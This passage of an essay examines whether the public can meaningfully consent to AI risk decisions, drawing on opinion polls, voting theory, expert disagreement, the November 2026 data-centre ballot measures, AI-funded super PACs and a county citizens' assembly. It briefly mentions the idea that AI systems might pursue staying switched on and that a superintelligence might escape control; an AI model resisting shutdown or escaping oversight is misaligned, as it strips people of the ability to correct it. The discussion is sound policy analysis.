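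The closest thing to a measure of public understanding is a survey that the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, has run since December 2022. It asks about 300 American adults on a paid survey site to list three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years, without mentioning AI. The Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports that 34% listed AI, up from 7% in the first survey and 24% in December 2025. The margin of error for a sample of that size is at least five points, and the Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful on its own.

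The upward trend is more believable than the level. But the question measures whether people connect AI with extinction, not whether they understand the connection. Someone who writes "robots" because of a film counts as aware, while an engineer who has read the arguments and still ranks nuclear war, a pandemic and an asteroid higher does not.

Films seem to influence what some people picture when they think of AI. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. About three in ten named chatbots, and about one in ten named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. When pollsters ask whether "AI" is dangerous, respondents are therefore judging different technologies.

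A pollster could properly test public understanding of AI risk at little cost. She could show people four statements about extinction, two made by company heads and two invented, and ask which are real. She could also ask them to pick the correct definition of superintelligence from three options, with "a faster chatbot" and "a conscious robot" as the wrong answers. Most people would probably do badly, but that is a guess until somebody runs the test.

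### How ignorance damages a decision

Public agreement can give a government the right to take a decision only if it is the decision people thought they were agreeing to. Developers train an AI model on data and can't read what it has learned the way they read ordinary code. A voter who thinks that programmers write an AI's rules will expect them to find a dangerous rule and delete it. If she votes to allow superintelligence, she is approving a machine that its makers can repair, which is much safer than the one they would build.

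People can misunderstand a policy as easily as they misunderstand AI. The Argument, an American magazine, found that voters would support a universal basic income if AI caused the widespread problems they fear. Its founder, Jerusalem Demsas, pointed out that their support depends on whether they imagine $50,000 each or $15,000. Support for "a pause on AI" is ambiguous in the same way, since some supporters may expect to lose nothing while others may expect to lose the chatbot they use at work.

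Voters can also reject a technology because they misunderstand its risks. In 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, Italians voted in a referendum against measures that supported nuclear power, and the country went on to close its reactors. Coal and oil kill far more people than nuclear power per unit of electricity, mainly through air pollution. Fear of a nuclear accident had outweighed the larger but less dramatic danger from fossil fuels. Similarly, voters who picture the Terminator when they think of AI could ban a medical AI that has nothing to do with superintelligence.

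A ban binds even people who never supported it, so voters' misunderstanding undermines its legitimacy more than a patient's misunderstanding undermines her refusal of an operation. It seems fair to let a poorly informed public refuse a risk of extinction for now, since people usually lose less from a delay than from a permanent ban and can learn in the meantime. A permanent ban would be much harder to justify on the same basis.

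Ignorance also weakens voters' control over officials after a decision is made. To punish a bad decision at the next election, voters need to know who made it and whether it was bad. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a third of Americans surveyed in February and March weren't sure whether the federal government or the states should take the lead on regulating AI. This uncertainty is reasonable, but people with no view on who should act will struggle to hold anyone responsible for inaction.

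Weak public understanding does more damage when the risk is existential. If an official lets a company take a 5% risk of extinction, there is a 95% chance that it doesn't happen and the official looks sensible. Voters can object only if they understand the risk itself, because the harm is unlikely to occur, and if it does, no voters will be left to respond. The harm from a restriction can be just as hard to see. If a ban in 2027 delays a drug, a patient who dies in 2035 for lack of it won't know that the ban was responsible.

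When the public can't follow an issue, somebody else tends to settle it. *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI* (Lahlou, 2025) argues that governments overwhelmed by the complexity of AI end up leaving it to the market, often without deciding to. Lahlou offers no measurements, and lobbying could explain much of the same inaction. Still, a legislator whose voters can't tell good AI policy from bad has little to gain by mastering the subject, and AI companies will readily lend her their experts. Control over restrictions can also shift from the public to security officials. When the US government cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026, very few citizens could judge whether it had good reason.

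The damage from weak public understanding may appear only years later, when people find out what others knew. Someone may read that the head of an AI company put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25% and kept building the technology. She may feel like a patient who learns after an operation what her surgeon didn't tell her, even if she would have agreed to the operation anyway. If a government exaggerates a danger to win support for a ban, people who later find out will trust its next warning less, even if that warning is true.

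People are likely to feel more deceived about a proposal if they thought they had understood it. In *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, the political scientist David Altman (2026; not OpenAI's Sam Altman) argues that AI summaries of complicated proposals let voters feel informed while they miss the legal details and trade-offs, so they end up voting on "a simplified shadow of the proposal".

### What a majority hides

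Suppose that 64% of people favour a policy and 40% pass a test of the facts relevant to it. We can't tell from these figures whether most informed people favour the policy.

The share of the population that both passed the test and favours the policy could be anywhere from 4% to 40%. It is 4% (64 − 60) if all of the 60% who failed the test favour the policy, and 40% if everyone who passed does.

| How knowledge and support overlap | Informed supporters, as a share of everyone | Support among informed people |
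|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 4% | 10% |
| No connection between them | 25.6% | 64% |
| As much as possible | 40% | 100% |

So the same overall majority is possible whether informed people reject the policy by nine to one or back it unanimously. This is true whether the policy is to build superintelligence or to ban it.

The minimum share of informed supporters depends on how hard the test is. If 74% of people pass, as they would on the question about definitive answers, informed supporters must make up at least 38% of the population, just over half of those who passed. If only 28% pass, as on the question about how chatbots respond, there might be no informed supporters. Campaigners can therefore dismiss a poll by setting a harder test or defend it by setting an easier one.

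Pollsters can remove most of this uncertainty by asking the same people both sets of questions and reporting how those who passed would vote. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025 and found that those who knew more about AI agreed more strongly that it requires regulation, even after controlling for age, education and income. On that very general question, support is probably higher among informed people than among the public as a whole.

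This doesn't show what informed people think of a particular ban or training run. It also doesn't show what everyone else would want if they knew more, because people who choose to learn about AI may differ from the rest in other ways. To find that out, researchers would have to inform a sample of ordinary people and ask them again.

### Whether voters can manage without the knowledge

Voters rarely study a policy in detail, but they can often do well by following someone they trust. In 1988 Californians voted on five complicated proposals for insurance reform. Arthur Lupia surveyed voters in Los Angeles for "Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias" (1994) and found that people who knew little about the proposals voted much like people who knew a lot, as long as they knew which ones the insurance industry favoured. The industry's position worked as a cue, a simple piece of information that stands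 in for detailed knowledge.

That cue was useful because everyone understood what insurers wanted. An AI company is much harder to interpret when its chief executive warns that the technology might be catastrophic, opposes a complete ban on it and keeps building it. Voters may disagree about whether the warning is a brave admission or advertising.

People seem to use trust when they think about AI, though the evidence is mixed. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that those who trusted the government more were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced AI, while those who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant effect of either kind of trust across the seven countries they studied. But they asked only whether AI requires regulation.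 People can easily accept that whomever they trust, so trust may matter more when the policy is drastic.

Most Americans don't trust the institutions they might rely on for guidance about AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten lack confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans without confidence in government regulation fell from 70% to 61%, while the share of Democrats rose by 20 points to 74%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican in that period, so people may have been judging the president more than the regulators. Judging regulation by who is president helps voters support their party, but not assess whether a training run is safe.

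People accept many laws they don't understand. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reports that the public knows little about laws such as the EU's AI Act. Hardly anyone would call the Act void for that reason, since an elected parliament passed it and a later one can amend it. Ignorance alone clearly doesn't make a law illegitimate, because people can live under the law, notice what it does to them and vote for someone who will repeal it. They could correct nearly any bad restriction on AI this way, but not a superintelligence that escapes control.

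The best reply is that people don't need technical knowledge to know what they value. A passenger doesn't have to understand aerodynamics to refuse a flight with a one in twenty chance of crashing. A mother can know that she won't risk her children's lives for a cure for cancer, even if she believes that ChatGPT looks up its answers in a database. On this view, most existing surveys test the wrong facts, because people need to understand the kind of facts that a comprehension quiz before a vote would cover, such as the fact that nobody can opt out.

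This is largely right, and it makes the public look more competent than the quiz scores do. But voters still need facts to judge which policies would lead to the outcomes they value. Two mothers who care equally about their children could vote in opposite ways on a pause because one thinks it would give researchers time to make AI safe and the other thinks a more reckless country would take the lead. At least one of them would be voting against what she wants because she is wrong about what a pause would do.

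### When a large group does better than its members

Perhaps individual mistakes cancel out, as Condorcet's jury theorem promises when voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong. If each of 1,001 voters is right with probability p, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(1001, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 501 to k = 1001,

where C(1001, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of 1,001. When voters do only slightly better or worse than a coin toss, the result depends heavily on how many of them there are.

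| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 51% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 49% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 49% |
| 101 | 58% | 42% |
| 1,001 | 74% | 26% |
| 10,001 | 98% | 2% |

Under Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority of millions of voters is almost certain to be right if each voter has a 51% chance of being right, and almost certain to be wrong if that chance is 49%. Nobody can measure voters' accuracy that finely on a question such as whether a new kind of AI will stay under control. The theorem is therefore a reason to trust the majority only if we already believe that voters are at least slightly better than chance.

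The assumption of independence is even more fragile. Suppose that 100 of the 1,001 voters copy the same chatbot, which is also right 51% of the time. Each voter is still right 51% of the time, but the 100 now vote as a block, which is usually enough to decide the result. The probability that the majority is right falls from 74% to about 51%, so the other 901 voters add almost nothing to the chatbot's accuracy. Real voters share sources on a much larger scale. According to Gottfried and colleagues, 44% of American adults use ChatGPT, and about four in ten use chatbots to search for information.

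If the 2,301 respondents to the Searchlight survey had voted on how chatbots produce answers, the mistaken view that chatbots look answers up in a database would have won by 45% to 28%. Asking more people would only have made the wrong result more certain, because so many share the same misconception.

### Whether experts should decide instead

If voters know so little, experts might be better placed to decide. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares the electorate to a jury. He argues that just as defendants have a right not to be imprisoned on the verdict of jurors who ignored the evidence, citizens have a right not to live under an incompetent electorate's decisions. He also takes seriously the idea of giving more power to people who know more.

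The argument for letting experts decide instead of the public is appealing in the case of AI because the subject is technical, some of the evidence is too dangerous to publish, and the models may improve faster than any government can organise a vote. Leaving the decision to experts could also have prevented Italy's mistake of voting against nuclear power.

However, AI experts disagree, and some of them also lack relevant knowledge. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey of 111 AI experts who fell into two camps, those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This theory is central to the case for worrying about extinction.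 A government that handed the decision to AI experts would mostly be choosing people who had never heard of it. It could choose AI safety specialists instead, but many of them took up the subject because they were already worried.

Two researchers in the field have warned against leaving the decision to such specialists. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk when they wrote *Democratising Risk* (2021). They describe the study of human extinction as a small field that clusters around Oxford, Cambridge and San Francisco, depends heavily on money from billionaires and has growing influence on governments. They call it "highly risky" to give such a tiny minority privileged influence over the fate of humanity.

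Cremer and Kemp mainly object to the values behind the field's dominant approach, which they say combines three unusual beliefs: that technology should take people beyond their present biological limits, that the right action is the one that produces the most total wellbeing, and that effects on the very distant future matter most. They accept that an unpopular belief may be true, but they worry that an expert can build such beliefs into a risk estimate that looks neutral.

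Voters can misunderstand expert warnings because of how existential risk is defined. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to found the study of existential risk, counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a world that banned superintelligence forever and lived in peace for a billion years might have suffered one. An expert who used it could report that a ban carries a high existential risk, and a voter would reasonably think the ban might kill her.

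Cremer and Kemp expect the public to be a useful check, though they don't think it is always wise. In a revised version of the essay, *Democratising Risk* (2024), they doubt that ordinary citizens would ever sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in humanity's chances of a glorious future in space. They also fear what governments do in the name of safety. The threat of nuclear war led the United States to let the president alone order a nuclear attack. A government could similarly use the fear of superintelligence to justify mass surveillance, so their warning applies to restricting AI as well as to building it.

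The argument that democracies are also better at finding the truth is less convincing. It relies partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group of problem-solvers can beat a group of the individually best ones. The mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked that result in her 2014 paper "Does Diversity Trump Ability?" Even if the result holds, it applies only when everyone in the group is reasonably good at the problem and can recognise a better solution. It isn't clear that the public meets these conditions, since nearly half share the same wrong idea about chatbots.

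The philosopher David Estlund argues in *Democratic Authority* (2008) that even an expert who is always right doesn't thereby have the right to decide for other people. He adds that a well-educated group may share biases that do more harm than its knowledge does good, and that citizens can reasonably refuse to be ruled on the assumption that it has no such biases. The same argument applies to AI companies, whose staff know more about AI than almost anyone else. The public's ignorance doesn't give them the right to decide on its behalf, particularly when they have disclosed so little of what they know.

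Democracies already use experts without letting them rule. A legislature can appoint scientists to estimate a risk, decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, and dismiss the scientists if they do their job badly. Most voters couldn't follow the calculations, but they could understand the limit on acceptable risk and vote against the legislators who set it. For AI, this would work only if the scientists reported the chance that everyone dies separately from the chance that humanity falls short of someone's hopes for its future.

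## What polls and elections show about public agreement

A legislature that wants to set a limit on AI risk has to find out what limit people would accept. American pollsters have asked people about superhuman AI, and in November 2026 American voters decided dozens of local measures on data centres, the buildings that house the computers used to train and run AI models. Nobody designed the polls or the ballot measures to collect informed consent, but a response that doesn't meet the standard for consent may still count as a refusal.

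### A majority that said "not yet"

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, published the survey that comes closest to a direct question about it. The survey came out on 19 October 2025, three days before the institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence. A polling firm questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The survey used the term "superhuman AI" for superintelligence, and respondents first read that supporters expected enormous benefits from it and that critics warned of extreme risks.

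The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of respondents thought companies should either never develop superhuman AI or wait until it is proven safe and controllable. Only 5% wanted it as quickly as possible. The polling firm's slides, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), show that 30% chose "never", so about 34% must have chosen to wait for proof. Another 16% were content with normal business processes or maximum speed, and the firm classed a separate 16% as ambiguous.

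These figures count against the claim that the American public has agreed. Even if we count everyone outside the 64% as a yes, including the undecided, only 36% agree. The figures are weaker evidence that the public has refused. The people who said "never" refused outright, but those who wanted proof would drop their objection once they had it, and they were not asked whose proof they would accept. Respondents also had no reason to think their answers would permit or forbid anything, and people may answer more carefully when the result binds them.

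The sponsor's views probably affected the wording more than the sampling. "Until it is proven safe" is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention how long the proof might take or who might die waiting for a cure. The survey did also ask about benefits, and 58% considered an end to disease, ageing and death a good reason to build superhuman AI, while 66% considered possible extinction a good reason not to.

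Some respondents seem to have agreed with whatever the pollster proposed. The survey asked about several approaches to AI separately, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development while 64% supported an immediate pause, so at least 37% (73 + 64 − 100) supported both. Those answers are consistent if these respondents wanted a pause first and regulated development afterwards. The answers from people who work in AI are harder to explain. In that group, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, so at least 4% supported both.

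The survey also tested respondents' knowledge of what AI can already do. In the top-scoring quarter, 79% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% in the lowest-scoring group. Ignorance of AI is therefore unlikely to explain the worry, though the score measures knowledge of present systems and is weak evidence of whether people understood the risk.

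### Independent polls, at home and abroad

Independent pollsters also find that Americans want caution. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) cites a Gallup poll that mentioned a tradeoff, in which 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that nearly three-quarters of voters were more likely to support a candidate who favoured stricter guardrails (WSHU, *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds*, 2026). In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 Americans, 64% disagreed that building data centres rapidly was mainly a good thing (Reuters, 2026).

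Other polls clearly show public unease about AI too, but they asked about rules and buildings, so they can't confirm the Future of Life Institute's 64% figure on superhuman AI. For example, someone can want strict guardrails because she expects superintelligence and wants it built properly.

Polls from other countries are more mixed. When YouGov polled British adults in early 2025 for ControlAI, another group that campaigns against superintelligence, 60% favoured outlawing AI that is smarter than humans. That spring, the Pew Research Center asked a broader question in 25 countries. The median share of people who felt more concerned than excited about AI was 34%, with national figures of 50% in the United States and 16% in South Korea. Americans were among the most worried people Pew surveyed, so a world vote could go differently from an American one. However, Pew asked only how people felt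 about AI, so its results don't show whether they would accept a risk of extinction.

Opinion has also shifted over time, sometimes towards less fear. In April 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned that AI could end the human race. By March 2025 the figure had fallen to 37%, as the Future of Life Institute notes, although AI had become much more capable. A government could not have relied on either figure as the public's final answer for more than a couple of years.

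### Why a polled majority can mean less than it seems

People judge AI differently depending on whether a pollster asks about their daily lives or about society. In a November 2025 poll of 1,005 voters, described in Fox News' *How do voters feel about AI?*, half thought AI was good for their daily lives, but only 37% thought it was good for society. Campaigners for and against AI could therefore both support their case with accurate figures from the same poll.

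Poll results also depend on how pollsters treat undecided people. In the Reuters poll, 57% would oppose a data centre in their community and 14% were fine with one, which leaves 29% who took neither side. Excluding that 29% raises opposition to 80% (57 ÷ 71). Quinnipiac's September poll found 72% opposed. Opposition may have grown over the summer, but at least part of the 15-point gap between the two polls could come from how hard each pollster pushed undecided people to choose.

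A majority may also hold an opinion without caring much about it, and a politician can safely ignore even a large majority that will vote on other issues. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites a New York Times/Siena poll from October 2026 in which less than 1% of the electorate named AI and data centres as the most important issue in their vote for Congress. In a Gallup poll, they came tenth of 11 issues, ahead of only climate change.

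People can refuse consent to something even if they consider it a low priority, though. Most people would refuse to let a stranger drive their car, but hardly any would name this as the most important issue facing the country. Low priority does make a poll less useful as evidence of what people would accept in a bargain. A voter who would like a pause on AI might give it up for lower petrol prices, and a poll about AI alone can't reveal this.

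### Forty-one votes on data centres

Local ballot measures avoid some of these problems because voters know the result may bind them. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres. The side favouring limits won 40 of them, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), written for Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

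| Measure | Result | Number | Of which in Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ban | Passed | 5 | 3 |
| Partial ban, often on large centres only | Passed | 12 | 8 |
| Six-month moratorium | Passed | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on zoning, voter approval or financial guarantees | Passed | 5 | 4 |
| Advisory measure against data centres | Passed | 2 | 0 |
| Advisory measure in favour | Rejected | 7 | 1 |
| Rezoning or another step towards construction | Rejected | 6 | 5 |
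| Extra review of large projects (Harwood, North Dakota) | Rejected | 1 | 0 |

News reports give several other totals. On the morning after the vote, Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* counted 45 measures, 20 of them in Ohio, with some results still missing. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* (2026) cites a count of 47, of which 44 had gone against data centres, one had gone in favour and two were undecided. The totals differ partly because people count different things. The tracker that several outlets used, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), included measures whose question was about data centres, as well as voter-approval rules written to stop one.

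The number 47 also appears in Ballotpedia's figures for the whole year, which Chen (2026) reports in *Ballot measures signal tougher local terms for data-center expansion*. Voters had decided 47 of at least 50 measures and favoured limits in 46. These figures match the election-day total exactly once we exclude the six measures settled before November, all in favour of limits, and the three due in December. On each of these counts, voters favoured limits on data centres in nearly every measure they decided.

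Ohio accounts for 21 of the 41 measures, in 18 places, and voters sided against data centres on all 21. The majorities ranged from 53% to 87%, according to WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026). Yet an Ohio Northern University poll that October had found only 55% of adults in the state opposed to data centres in their communities, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). The most likely explanation is that campaigners put measures on the ballot where opposition was already strong, so winning 40 of the 41 votes doesn't show that nearly all American towns would vote the same way.

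Most of these votes look valid as refusals of data centres. The question was fairly specific, the voters lived nearby, and 32 of the 41 measures were more than advisory. In Wilmington, Ohio, voters reversed four rezoning decisions officials had made in February. Voters in Piqua banned large data centres and also removed three commissioners from office, after the city had approved a project for Meta.

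Harwood, the exception, shows how a vote can fail to measure consent. The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour* (2026) reports that construction of a huge data centre began there less than a month after the town's roughly 800 residents learned of it. A group of residents proposed stricter reviews for such projects. The mayor and the chamber of commerce campaigned against this, a councilman feared that the developer would take its tax revenue elsewhere, and about three-quarters of voters opposed the proposal. The organiser, Michael Swartz, complained that with the description the town put on the ballot, "even I would’ve voted no", though he had an interest in blaming the wording. Still, residents voted on how to review projects when the biggest one was already under construction, so the result is poor evidence that they would have agreed to the data centre beforehand.

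### Whether voters gave a mandate on AI risk

Opposing a data centre is different from opposing superintelligence. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August 2026 survey in which 1,000 Americans explained their views on data centres in their own words. Most talked about water, noise and money. Environmental damage came up in 28% of answers, quality of life in 15% and utility bills in 10%. About 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and the industry, including one respondent who wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to the Future of Life Institute's position.

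The measures would also do little to protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. Many apply only to centres that draw more than 25 megawatts or only for 180 days, and state law often protects projects already approved, according to The National Law Review's advice to developers, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A company that can't build in Piqua can build in another state or abroad, and a model trained there would pose the same risk of extinction to the people of Piqua.

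The case for a mandate on AI rests more on the congressional elections, in which the Democrats won both chambers. In a national voter poll reported by CNN, 23% called AI and data centres crucial to their vote, 33% called them a major factor, and 57% expected AI mostly to hurt society. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026) puts the last figure at two-thirds, citing NBC. CNN's number fits better with the state results, which run from 55% in Mississippi to 58% in Ohio. NPR's *Here's how some key demographic groups voted in the midterms* (2026) explains that SSRS polled tens of thousands of voters for several news outlets, so two networks reporting the same figure may not be independent evidence for it.

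Although 23% of voters called the issue crucial, less than 1% put it first. These figures are compatible because a voter can call five issues crucial but put only one first. The question also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about their electricity bill gave the same answer as someone afraid of extinction.

The Cato Institute concludes that AI was on many voters' minds but wasn't a defining issue, and that the economy dominated. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on President Trump, with most voters unhappy about his tariffs, his immigration policy and the war with Iran. When NBC asked voters to name the country's most important problem, the economy led with 39%, followed by the state of democracy with 32%. AI doesn't appear in the early results that Gândul published in *Primele exit-poll-uri de la alegerile din Statele Unite*.

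Others drew a much clearer conclusion from the result. The libertarian magazine Reason headlined its report *It was a data center election after all* (2026). In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report that some members of Congress see their success as a mandate to act against the technology industry. Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

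Some evidence supports this reading. The researchers writing in The Conversation found that opponents of data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after allowing for party, ideology and demographics. But Trump had loudly supported data centres, so some people may have turned against them because they disliked him. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republicans. For those voters at least, something else mattered more than data centres.

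Cato seems right about what decided the election, and Casar may well be right about how nervous it will make politicians, but neither reading implies that voters gave Congress a mandate on extinction. Clark (2026) reports in *Data Centers Are on the Ballot* that Sherrod Brown, who won Ohio's Senate seat, promised in an advertisement to make data centres pay the full cost of their electricity. Voters who liked that promise agreed to a policy on electricity. In Georgia, Senator Jon Ossoff spoke of tech titans who build bunkers while warning that their AI "risks human extinction", but he said this in his victory speech, after the voting.

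Even a winning candidate who had campaigned for a ban on superintelligence would struggle to show that voters had chosen the ban, because people may vote for the candidate they agree with on most issues while disagreeing on that one.

| Voter | Prices | Immigration | Superintelligence | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agrees with A | agrees with B | agrees with B | B |
| 2 | agrees with B | agrees with A | agrees with B | B |
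| 3 | agrees with B | agrees with B | agrees with A | B |
| 4 | agrees with A | agrees with A | agrees with A | A |
| 5 | agrees with A | agrees with A | agrees with A | A |

Candidate B wins by three votes to two, yet three of the five voters agree with candidate A on each of the three issues (prices, immigration and superintelligence). Political scientists call this Ostrogorski's paradox. B would win with a majority against her position on superintelligence, whether she had promised to ban it or to allow it.

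Candidates who made AI central to their campaigns have the strongest claim to a mandate on it. Manny Rutinel, the architect of Colorado's AI law, did so and won a seat in the House. His voters had a fair chance to know they were electing someone who would regulate AI. But he represents only one of 435 districts, and a promise to regulate AI is much broader than a promise to refuse a particular risk.

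### What AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections, tried to influence who would write AI rules. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First wants stricter oversight. One of its groups had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026).

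NDTV Profit reports that Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that shows $79 million in spending across 68 congressional seats. NDTV Profit's larger combined total may include other contests, such as the race for governor of Florida.

Ten of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of those 48 races undecided at the time of the count. Leading the Future's higher win rate doesn't show that it had more influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won without help. Both networks largely withdrew before the general election. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept in which only 5% of their direct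 spending went to contested races in November.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's law on frontier models, while Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the money spent against Bores may have helped defeat him but not his policy. That spending also caused a backlash, and Brockman dropped a planned donation of $25 million after OpenAI employees protested. In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

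Some candidates disagreed with the groups that backed them. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Clark reports about $173 million in campaign spending about data centres, which is more than either network's budget, and almost all of it was negative.

For consent, the content of the AI-funded advertisements matters more than their cost. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) quotes one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies and another that repeated Trump's praise for a congresswoman from Utah. Gold describes an early advertisement for a Texas candidate that mentioned only "promoting American technology investment". Voters who saw these could not have known they were taking part in a dispute about AI, so their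 votes can't count as agreement with either side.

People with a financial stake in AI also funded both networks. Voters could hear well-financed cases for light rules and for stricter ones, but neither network argued that nobody should build superintelligence. The networks may still influence Congress after the election, because stopping a bill is easier than passing one. A spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

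### What a valid mandate or referendum would need

An election can give a mandate on AI risk only if the candidates say before the vote what they would permit or forbid, and disagree about it. The New York primary did not meet the second condition, because a voter who cared about AI safety could choose either leading candidate. The issue must also matter enough to decide votes. Pollsters could check this by asking voters on election day which candidate they would have chosen if the two had swapped positions on superintelligence.

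The great advantage of a referendum is that people can vote on AI separately from issues such as prices and immigration. But it needs a question that makes clear what will happen after each answer. In 2016 British voters chose to leave the European Union by 52% to 48%, and Parliament then argued for more than three years about what kind of departure they had voted for. If a country voted to "stop dangerous AI", there could be a similar argument about whether the vote applied to each large model.

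Voters in Grove City, Ohio, passed a better-designed rule in November, with 54.6% in favour. It requires a citywide vote on any development that covers 50 acres or more, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Ordinary building needs no vote. A national law could similarly require public approval for any training run above a set level of computing power or tested capability, and leave ordinary AI products alone. Legislators would have to keep revising the level, since developers learn to do more with less computing power. A country's voters could also refuse a risk only from companies that their government controls.

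Someone independent of both campaigns should write and test the question, or the losing side will make Swartz's complaint with good reason. Campaigners should have to disclose who pays for their advertisements, and any advertisement funded by AI money should be labeled as such. The vote also has to come before the training run. Permitting the risk should take a supermajority, and forbidding it for a few years should take a simple majority.

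The United States has no procedure for a national referendum, so Congress would have to create one or leave the matter to the states. Ohio shows how slow the process can be when citizens have to start it themselves. The group Conserve Ohio wants a statewide vote in 2027 on banning data centres above 25 megawatts, and its volunteers began collecting signatures in April 2026. By mid-November they had about 150,000, according to WVXU's *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (2026). The requirement had been 413,387, but it is set at a tenth of the votes cast for governor, and the record turnout will probably raise it above 459,000. At their pace so far, the volunteers would reach that number in the spring of 2028.

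## Asking citizens who have had time to learn and deliberate

A referendum reaches the whole electorate, but most voters will spend little time on the question. A citizens' assembly involves far fewer people, who spend much more time on it. Organisers choose members by lot to represent a population, and the members hear evidence, question experts, argue with one another and then recommend or decide. Their conclusion is a fair guide to what other people would think after the same effort. It is harder to say whether that conclusion can bind people who never made the effort.

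### How an assembly works

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held an assembly in the spring of 2026 on whether and how its government should use AI. Barrett and Greene, who write about local government, report that the organisers mailed 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more through social services to reach people without a permanent address. From the replies, the organisers picked 40 people who roughly matched the county's population, and 29 took part. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that the work took about 40 hours over three weekends.

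KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes the process. Each member received $500, and the organisers provided childcare. On the first weekend, members heard from and questioned experts in technology, law and government, then split into small groups to review the AI tools the county already had. On the second weekend, they acted out scenes, such as a heart attack patient trying to get help from an obtuse AI phone operator, and drafted proposals. One group wanted the county to drop any system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought 5% was a better limit. On the third weekend, they voted anonymously by phone, and a recommendation needed 80% support.

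Thirty-five recommendations passed. A recommendation that AI should help county employees and not replace whole departments narrowly failed, with 79% in favour. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have carried it.

The county council had voted 3–1 to hold the assembly but promised only to consider the results (HeraldNet, *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots*, 2026). In July the council formally recognised the assembly's work (Richmond, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*, 2026), but this was a courtesy without the force of law.

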